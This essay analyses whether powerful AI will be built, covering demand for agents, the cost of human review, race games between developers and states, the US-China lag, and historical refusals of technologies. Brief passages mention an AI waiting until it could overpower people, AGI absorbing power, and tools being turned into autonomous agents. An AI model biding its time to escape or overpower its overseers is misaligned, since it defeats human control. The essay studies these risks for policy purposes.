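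Users of the proposed AI would have to act on its answers themselves. That might not matter much to a company developing drugs, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years however quickly someone reads the answers. It would matter a great deal to a company that wanted AI to pay its invoices, because a person would still have to pay them. Buyers can't yet test the trade-off, since the proposal is a research plan and its most reliable version might need very large amounts of computing.

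Checking agents' actions would probably be easier to sell. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. Companies afraid of what an agent might do would have good reason to pay for this check. But the check would make agents safer to use, and so strengthen the incentive to build them.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how somebody could turn their system into an agent. A user could ask the system what to do next to achieve a goal, do it, report what happened, and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. They want technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this, but they expect competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that act for themselves. Aguirre similarly worries that it may be hard to build a very general and capable tool that nobody can easily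 make autonomous.

### What customers chose in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 most people used AI through chat assistants, which answered questions and left users to act on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser, and in February Anthropic released Claude Code, which could edit and run a programmer's files. By 2026 many of the large companies in McKinsey's survey were expanding their use of agents, and OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Customers could have stayed with chat assistants, which were cheaper and already very good, but many paid for systems that could work alone for longer. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, developers make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

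But they kept people in the process. Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details. By default, Claude Code asks permission before changing a file, although users can turn the requests off with an option that has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. People still review and test the code that AI writes. This fits Branwen's point about the slowest step and helps explain why software releases have risen so much less than coding activity. Companies kept people involved even though doing so gave up much of the possible gain in speed.

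Errors are a good reason to do so. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability s. A person can check the result for a cost c, and can redo a failed task for a cost R. A failure that nobody notices does damage D. If the check catches every failure, checking costs c + (1 − s)R on average, and not checking costs (1 − s)D. So it pays to drop the check only if

D < R + c / (1 − s)

If redoing the task takes four hours at $100 an hour and checking takes one, R is $400 and c is $100. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI's agents reached on research tasks of about this length, it pays to drop the check only if an unnoticed failure costs less than about $585. At a 99% success rate the limit is $10,400. If a failure would cost $1 million, the check remains worthwhile until the agent fails less than about once in 10,000 tasks. (If reviewers miss many of the failures, perhaps because they have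 lost the skill to spot them, checking is worth less and companies should drop it sooner.)

This suggests that customers keep a person involved because agents are unreliable, and that in many kinds of work they would stop paying for the person if agents became reliable enough. They would do so first where mistakes do little harm, and much later, or never, where one mistake could ruin them.

Customers' purchases so far don't settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Drexler. A programming agent that works for six hours and then stops is a planner by Carlsmith's definition, which includes systems that plan only when given a task, and it is also a bounded service of the kind Drexler had in mind. There is strong evidence of demand for such systems, but little so far of demand for systems with open-ended goals of their own.

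The forecast that people will build powerful AI doesn't depend on demand for agents. Drexler's services would together count as powerful AI, and so would a Scientist AI that was better at science than people are. Aguirre's tools might not, because people would remain central to the work and the law would limit how much computing power the tools could use. But that outcome would require governments to pass and enforce such laws, since customers have shown no sign of preferring less capable AI.

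## Why rivals might build what they think is dangerous

An AI system that wiped out humanity would kill its makers too. So it might seem that nobody has an incentive to build a system they think is likely to do that, however much customers would pay for it.

Dung argues that rivals might build dangerous AI because the danger is neither obvious nor certain. People can reasonably disagree about whether a particular system threatens humanity, partly because new abilities often appear without warning. He therefore expects some companies or states to seriously underestimate the danger, which gives them an incentive to go ahead even though it is against their interest. A major accident might correct their mistake, but Dung doubts that it would come in time, because an AI capable of enormous damage might also be able to wait until it could win.

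In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) puts more weight on actors who see the danger. She compares AI systems that would badly harm their makers to a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which engineers could build but nobody wants. People might build such systems by mistake, she writes, but "there is not some deep economic force pulling us to make them". Avoiding them might not take a treaty either, just as almost everyone avoids eating sand without any government arranging it.

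Grace and Dung disagree less than this suggests. Grace allows for actors who stay wrong about the danger, and for people who would gamble because the harms come late and they badly want a scientific triumph. Dung doesn't claim that people who saw the danger clearly would build the system anyway. The two disagree about how many of the actors able to build it will be wrong about the danger, and for how long.

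Neither argument covers someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to hold this view. In 2023 all three signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continued building AI afterward. For someone with this view, the decision whether to build may depend on what rivals will do.

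### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers can each race or pace. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 50. If both pace, they share a somewhat smaller prize safely and get 40 each. But if anyone races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe, in which nobody gets a prize and each side loses 200. On average, each developer then gets:

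- 40 if both pace
- 50(1 − p) − 200p, or 50 − 250p, if both race
- 100(1 − p) − 200p, or 100 − 300p, if it races alone
- −200p if it paces while the other races

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pace | Both race | Race alone | Pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 45 | 94 | −4 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 | 70 | −20 |
| 30% | 40 | −25 | 10 | −60 |

If p is below 0.04, racing suits both developers, because each gets more when both race than when both pace.

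Between 4% and 20%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had paced. At 10%, each gets 25 by racing when they could have had 40 by pacing.

When the danger is above 20%, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A developer that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too, because the 40 it gets is more than it could get by racing alone. But a developer that expects its rival to race will also race, because at 30% danger it loses 25 by racing and 60 by pacing. The greater the danger, the less sure a developer has to be that its rival will pace. At 30%, pacing is the better bet if the rival is at least 54% likely to pace. At 50%, a 22% likelihood is enough.

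A developer can have an incentive to race even if it believes that racing is more likely to hurt it than help it. It can judge the danger correctly, as long as it thinks its rival underestimates it. Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other at 10%. The second will race whatever the first does. The first knows this, so it races too. Dung's argument requires only that some actors underestimate the danger, and in a game like this, they can lead others who don't underestimate it to race as well.

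These results depend on the numbers, and above all on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer creates a 30% risk and two create a 45% risk, a developer whose rival is racing loses 62.5 on average by joining and 60 by pacing, so it should pace. The results also depend on the size of the safe prize. If two pacers got 60 each, mutual racing would never be better for both than mutual pacing, and the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 13%. Finally, the game includes no penalty for losing to a rival. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation would count it as a heavy loss, and so would be more willing to join a race that has already begun.

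### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers, unlike those in the game above, can choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and the AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the teams' enmity.

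If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = μ / (en), capped at 1, which is full safety. When μ = 1, two teams at full enmity each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams at full enmity and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. If two fully hostile teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow gives up safety to protect it.

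This model helps explain why competition could make AI more dangerous. It can't show that anyone will build AI, because its teams can't stop and one of them always wins. At full enmity, a team also considers disaster no worse than a rival's success, so the model leaves out bitter rivals who would still rather lose the race than die.

Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant these assumptions but argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. They also argue that a system stronger than every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and that the few people who did control it could overthrow democracy at home.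 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back alone. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, which makes cooperation look easy. In the earlier game with a 30% risk, the threshold was 54%. Nobody can measure these payoffs, so the figures aren't evidence for the argument.

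Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will choose to build. But this comparison leaves out other dangers. The advantage of building would disappear if it added ten percentage points of risk from war or upheaval at home, or if inspections convinced Washington that the chance of China going ahead was only 10%.

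In a TIME essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) objects to comparing AI development to an arms race. One side can win an arms race by pulling ahead, but here the winner may be the AI itself. Aguirre similarly argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. If leaders came to believe this, they would expect to gain less from racing alone, and the race would become a stag hunt at a lower level of risk. The argument would have little effect on leaders who are confident that their own engineers can keep control.

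Later work allows one state to be ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whose authors include Dung and Aguirre, model two states that can pause to make superintelligence safe or race with a 15% chance that the winner loses control. The result depends on C, the cost of losing control divided by the gain from a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these ranges:

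- if C is below about 1.6, both race
- if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt
- if C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does

The last range doesn't exist in the simple game above. It appears here because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely, so pausing lowers the danger even if its rival races.

A large lead can make one state pause while the other races. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does, because it still has a 62% chance of winning if the laggard races. The laggard will race whatever the leader does, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". They think the conditions for a stable pause are limited at present but improving, since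 experts, voters and governments have become more worried about losing control. Much of their evidence comes from open letters, polls and summits in 2023 and 2024, which are better evidence of concern than of willingness to give up an advantage.

The forecast that people will build powerful AI depends partly on what the players do when they cooperate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause still end up with a superintelligence, and in the simple game two pacers still share a prize. Cooperation in both cases means pacing, which delays powerful AI but doesn't prevent it. Only Katzke and Futerman have the players agree not to build at all, and that agreement covers superintelligence. Two states could keep it and still build AI that outperforms people at science or hacking.

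### How much danger is worth accepting

The games above take the cost of a catastrophe as given. The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a rational society would accept for the sake of growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society decides how long to use it before switching it off for good. The best time to stop is when

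u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

Here u(c) is a person's well-being at consumption c, u′(c) is how much a little more consumption would add to it, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. As people get richer, each year of life is worth more to them and extra consumption is worth less, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

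How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. On this second assumption, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off risk of no more than one in seven. Jones also found that society would accept much more risk if AI lowered death rates, because people would then be risking years of life for the chance to live longer.

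In Jones's model, everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger, but an AI developer gets far more than the average share of the gains. Suppose success would multiply a founder's consumption by ten and an ordinary person's by 1.1. On the cautious assumption, the founder would accept a 13% chance of extinction and the ordinary person about 1.5%, even though both would lose their lives. A founder who put the risk at 10% would therefore have an incentive to go ahead even without a rival. This means Grace's argument applies only to people who put the risk higher or stand to gain less.

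A company that cared only about its share price would take even larger risks. If success would double its value and extinction would reduce it to zero, building the system would raise its expected value at any extinction risk below 50%, because this calculation omits the deaths of eight billion other people. Its directors would presumably accept much less risk than that, since they would die too. But self-interest might do less to deter them from risking a disaster that killed ten million strangers, since they and most of their wealth might survive it.

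### How many developers could go ahead

With more than two developers, restraint has to hold everywhere. If each of ten developers able to build a dangerous system has an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe enough to build, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with two developers and over 99% with fifty. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Each developer may judge the danger honestly and with reasonable care, but their judgements will differ, and the most optimistic one determines whether the system is built. The more developers there are, the further the most optimistic is likely to be from the truth.

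Cooperation in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to hold back if all the others do, also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If a developer is 95% sure that each of nine rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, it can be only 63% sure that all nine will.

In practice, developers' decisions aren't independent, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and watch each other's accidents. If all ten reached the same decision, the chance that anyone went ahead would be 10%, the same as for one developer. The true figure for ten developers lies between 10% and 65%. The chance also grows over time. A single developer with a 10% chance of going ahead each year has a 65% chance of doing so within ten years, so the curse is most serious for a forecast without a deadline.

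Few developers can afford to train a frontier model today. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which gives governments a place to intervene.

Dung expects that number to grow, and it could do so quickly. At the rates of improvement assumed earlier for algorithms and chips, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. A model that costs $10 billion today would cost about $135 million in three years and $8 million in five. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford that.

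Those rates assume that somebody keeps finding better algorithms, and the frontier developers do much of that work. If they stopped and nobody replaced them, cheaper chips alone would bring the $10 billion down to about $1.9 billion in five years, which is still more than most organisations could afford. Restraint by the leaders would therefore also limit how many others could go ahead anyway, at least for a while. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure above zero as irresistible. The few capable developers today partly determine how soon there will be many, at which point the unilateralist's curse makes restraint look hopeless.

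### The case against racing China

American companies and officials usually name China as the rival when they explain why they can't slow down. Dung, whose argument for building relied partly on rivalry between states, has since argued that states shouldn't race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revises them in three steps.

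| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks include war, misuse, a gradual loss of control to machines, and AI with goals of its own. Better engineering won't solve all of these, and a race leaves too little time to pass laws or negotiate with a rival. Much safety research tests whether systems are dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when they find danger.

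A small lead in AI may not be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. It might need AI many generations better than theirs, and a rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the state gets that far ahead.

Only the order of the payoffs is supposed to matter. In the first three rows, a state has no positive reason to hold back, since even in the third it gets 3 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of working together on safety and of verifiable agreements. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether such cooperation is available, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

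The paper also doesn't contradict Dung's forecast, because it argues that racing is a mistake and he predicted that some actors would make mistakes. Its argument could make the forecast less likely to come true only if it persuaded decision-makers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a government that assumes a race may cause one. They don't think any rival is certain to race whatever happens, so they take no position on what a state should do in that case. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it was racing to AGI. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence that year, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's roadmap doesn't amount to a national race, but it strongly suggests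 that some people in China want to build superintelligence.

### What an American slowdown would do to the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag the best American models by about seven months on average. That figure uses public release dates, so an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months as a rough correction for models that American companies haven't released yet.

The lag is so short partly because Chinese developers follow American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and they can buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It calculated that distillation cuts that lead by about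 half.

A slowdown in America would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Suppose American developers have a nine-month lead and work at half speed for a year. Their lead would shrink to three months if Chinese developers kept up their pace, but only to six if Chinese developers slowed by a quarter.

Limits on computing power would also shrink America's lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, gives America a 13-month lead, giving up half of its computing power would shorten that lead by a little over three months. If American companies kept building but released their models six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to copy them, and the gap between the best models on each side might not shrink at all. According to the analysis, the United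 States could probably regulate by itself without losing its lead.

These numbers are uncertain. The distillation estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and China could also steal models outright. Distillation may also become harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will slow it less. China seems to be closest to America in programming, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

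Still, given these estimates, it is hard to argue that any slowdown at all would give China the lead. There is less support for the hope that an American halt would prevent powerful AI. If China is 14 months behind and has a sixteenth of the computing power, it would take longer to build powerful AI alone, perhaps much longer, but nothing in these figures suggests that it would never succeed.

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that no lead feels large enough, because anxiety about China doesn't depend mainly on measurements. When benchmarks show China months behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage.

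Qian finds most of these advantages weak or irrelevant. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack advanced chips, which electricity can't replace. It trains many scientists, but of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Its surveillance produces enormous amounts of data, but little of the specialised data that developers now need most.

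A government can reasonably want a lead over its rivals without saying how large, because nobody knows how many months of lead amount to a military advantage, and estimates of how far behind a rival is could be wrong by several months. But if it never decides how much lead it needs, it can't tell when it has enough. One way to extend the lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, so a country could go faster for years in order to be able to slow down later. An exaggerated fear of China would give it the same incentive to race as a well-founded one, until somebody persuaded it that the fear was exaggerated.

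## What past technologies show about refusal

Competition can push people to build technologies they fear, but people have sometimes turned down a valuable technology anyway. Premise 4, that nobody who wants to stop powerful AI will be able to, depends partly on how often people have done this and what made it possible.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues take a plainly determinist view of technology, arguing that people can't refuse the technologies that matter most. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it eventually reaches the floor.

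### The determinist argument

Barnett and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inventors who had the same idea at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

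These cases show that a single inventor is rarely indispensable. If Bell had refused to work on the telephone, Gray would probably have produced one at about the same time. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so this example can't show what happens when people try to stop a technology. The examples also include only inventions that came promptly. By contrast, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas mentions the flying shuttle in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). This simple device for speeding up weaving appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years.

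Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately, and infer from their similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed independently of theirs for more than 10,000 years. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids, money, a tax-collecting bureaucracy and a professional army.

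Convergence on this scale is little help in predicting when a technology will arrive or what form it will take. People in Mexico began to write more than two thousand years after people in Mesopotamia, and the Incas ran an empire with knotted cords instead of writing. The start-up founder Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, adds that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, although even without draft animals they could have used wheelbarrows. A determinist can fairly reply that isolated societies had nobody to copy, whereas AI companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. But that difference also means the Aztecs are poor evidence about AI.

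The failed attempts at suppression bear more directly on premise 4. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In each case, however, the technology already existed, and a government wanted to control who had it or how they used it. Britain, for example, wanted to keep its spinning machines to itself. Such efforts don't always fail quickly. China kept the secret of silk from the West for centuries.

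Barnett and colleagues accept that people have refused some technologies, and they offer a rule to explain which. Refusal can succeed if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology's advantage would take a long time to arrive. If the advantage is quick and overwhelming, they argue, governments may delay or regulate the technology but can't refuse it.

### Where the idea comes from

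Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier version, the technological completion conjecture, in works including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, if scientific and technological development doesn't cease. If this is right, a permanent ban on AI alone would eventually fail as long as other research continued. But "eventually" could mean a thousand years, and the conjecture doesn't cover the order in which technologies will arrive.

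It also doesn't explain why people who dislike a technology would end up with it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave a reason in 1993. As Fisher and Severini recount, he argued that superintelligent machines would give their owners such a large advantage that people would do anything to build them first.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a more general explanation, which he called military-economic adaptationism. A society can reject a technology that brings wealth or military strength, but its rivals may adopt it and then conquer that society, outcompete it or frighten it into adopting the technology too. Eventually the remaining societies all have the technology, even if most of their people never wanted it. This process resembles natural selection, and it works only where competition is strong enough that societies suffer for refusing.

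One of Maas's cases in Verfassungsblog fits this account well. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, while the country was mostly at peace and had little contact with outsiders. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. Competition did eventually lead Japan to rearm, but someone who predicted in 1650 that this would happen soon would have been wrong by two centuries.

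### How the rule fares on seven cases

| Technology | Expected gain, and who wanted it | What stopped or delayed it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cheap, clean electricity, for governments and power companies | Safety rules, local opposition and fear after accidents | Decades in some countries, but never worldwide |
| Nuclear weapons | Security and status, for governments | Alliances, treaties, cost and foreign pressure | Most programmes ended for good, but nine states have the weapons |
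| Human cloning | A genetic copy of a person, for a few would-be parents and doctors | Laws, moral disgust and danger to the child | About 30 years so far |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Freedom from inherited disease, for some parents and researchers | Laws and scientists' own norms | One scientist went ahead in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing, for armies | A treaty, and doubts about their usefulness | Since 1969 in the United States, but the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
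| Supersonic passenger flight | Half the travel time, for business travellers and aircraft makers | Noise rules and high fuel costs | No service since 2003 |
| Strong encryption | Private messages and safe payments, for banks, software companies and activists | American export controls | Less than a decade |

Supersonic flight fits the rule best. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but ordinary jets did it in seven or eight for a fraction of the fare. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land, which ruled out many of the best routes. Few passengers cared enough for anyone to fight the ban very hard. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it, so even this refusal may be temporary.

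Nuclear power also had substitutes, mainly coal and gas. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, safety oversight made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Before 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut costs by a constant fraction. After opposition reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. This complicates the rule, because the substitutes were cheaper partly as a result of the refusal, which suggests that keeping a technology from spreading can weaken the incentive to build it.

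Encryption, by contrast, had no substitute, its benefit was immediate, and anyone could copy the software for free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years over possible export violations, then dropped the case without charging him.

Human cloning tests the other half of the rule, since its advantage would be slow to arrive. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later. A state that cloned its best physicists would have to wait at least 25 years for the clones to grow up, and they might not choose physics. Barnett and colleagues say that refusing cloning for a single generation is little evidence about whether people can refuse a technology that brings quick benefits. They're right, but a thirty-year delay in building powerful AI would still be very long, and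 it would prove most forecasts that give a date wrong.

Germline editing shows how a refusal can break down. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Almost everyone had obeyed the norm against editing embryos, but one person was enough to break it. His experiment still didn't start a race, probably because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. By 2025 several American start-ups wanted to research embryo editing, so the norm may not last.

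### The two weapons

For nuclear weapons, the answer depends on whether we ask if anyone will build a technology or how many will. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. This strongly supports the view that somebody will build a weapon that has no equal. But Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear programmes they undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 22 to 29 of those programmes ended without leaving a lasting arsenal.

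The rule can explain some of this too. West Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. The United States could offer that protection only because it had already built the bomb, so later countries had an alternative that the first builder didn't. The forecast that people will build powerful AI comes true if even one builder succeeds, which makes the first bomb the better comparison.

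Biological weapons are harder to explain with the rule. The United States gave them up in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed to a treaty banning them. The weapons were slow, difficult to aim and likely to infect the attacker's own side, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons, so under the rule, refusal had a good chance of succeeding. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme in secret, employing tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

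A determinist can say that, under the rule, substitutes make refusal possible but don't guarantee it. Even so, the Soviet case suggests that an agreement can fail because neither side can see what the other is doing, and not only because the advantage is large. The treaty included no inspections, so the Soviet government could expect to cheat undetected, and it also suspected that the Americans were cheating.

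### Refusals that are harder to explain

AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. These are the right cases to look for because the actors went against their incentives.

Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, fit the rule worst. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the money at stake at $1–10 trillion. The benefit would have come almost immediately, but nobody ran a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics boards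 had good reason to be cautious, because they get far more blame for a trial that goes wrong than credit for one that goes well.

Geoengineering is similar. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could limit global warming. It would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A country that received only 1% of the benefits would gain $10–100 billion a year, enough to pay for the whole scheme by itself. But scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments. A determinist can reasonably reply that the largest benefits are still decades away. The taboo on the subject also proved fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

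In the case of challenge trials, the companies wouldn't have received the trillions. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way, so it had little reason to offend its regulators. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who gains the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. If that is the explanation, the rule should add that refusal can also succeed when the gains are quick and enormous but nobody in a position to act can keep much of them.

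That condition doesn't help much with AI, since developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it. In 2023, AI Impacts expected AI to be easier for companies to profit from than nuclear power or geoengineering. It also compared the value at stake in its cases with annual funding for AI, then about $100 billion. In 2026, four companies alone planned to spend about seven times that on data centres and other equipment, so people who want to refuse AI face much stronger interests than in 2023.

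### Whether the rule could turn out false

Drago objects that nothing could disprove the determinist view. Its defenders can say that any technology that arrives offered a decisive advantage, and that any that doesn't either lacked one or is merely late. He also notes that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages.

Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is normal, and the narrower claim can be tested by judging a technology's advantage before knowing the outcome. A forecaster could have judged in 1990 that encryption had no substitute and would be useful immediately, and in 1997 that cloning would bring benefits slowly. Both judgements would have led to correct predictions. A similar judgement about challenge trials would have led to an incorrect prediction, unless the forecaster had also asked who would profit.

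The claim that refusal only delays a technology is harder to defend, because any refusal so far might still turn out to be a delay. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a writer who mostly accepts determinism, uses the determinists' own metaphor of water flowing downhill to make this point. Plenty of water never reaches the valley floor, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology. A determinist would answer that the Amish don't have to defend themselves against a foreign army, and that their refusal doesn't stop anyone else from using tractors. But the claim about AI can't be tested unless it includes a deadline.

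Maas raises a different problem with the historical record, which is that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but pay little attention to abandoned projects. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Historians may also assume that a technology was abandoned because it never worked, when the people who abandoned it were worried about the risks. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment.

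Many of those still need proper study, and their number will probably shrink. Maas says, for example, that American buyers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century because they found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries seem a simpler explanation. A determinist can also argue that Teller's bomb would have been of little use, since existing bombs could already destroy any city. A long list of abandoned technologies that promised a quick and decisive advantage would count against the rule, but most of Maas's best-documented cases didn't promise one.

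Some failures of restraint are also missing from the record. If the Soviet scientist hadn't defected, the biological weapons treaty might have looked like a success for much longer. So the known cases could make refusal look either harder or easier than it is.

### Better coordination and other directions

Both Dafoe's mechanism and the determinists' examples come from a world of rival societies. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that this could change. He argues that humanity isn't very good at acting together yet but seems to be getting better, and that a civilisation that could act deliberately could also choose which technologies to develop. Bostrom made a related point in *The Future of Humanity*, that the growing scale of social organisation had created new opportunities for coordination.

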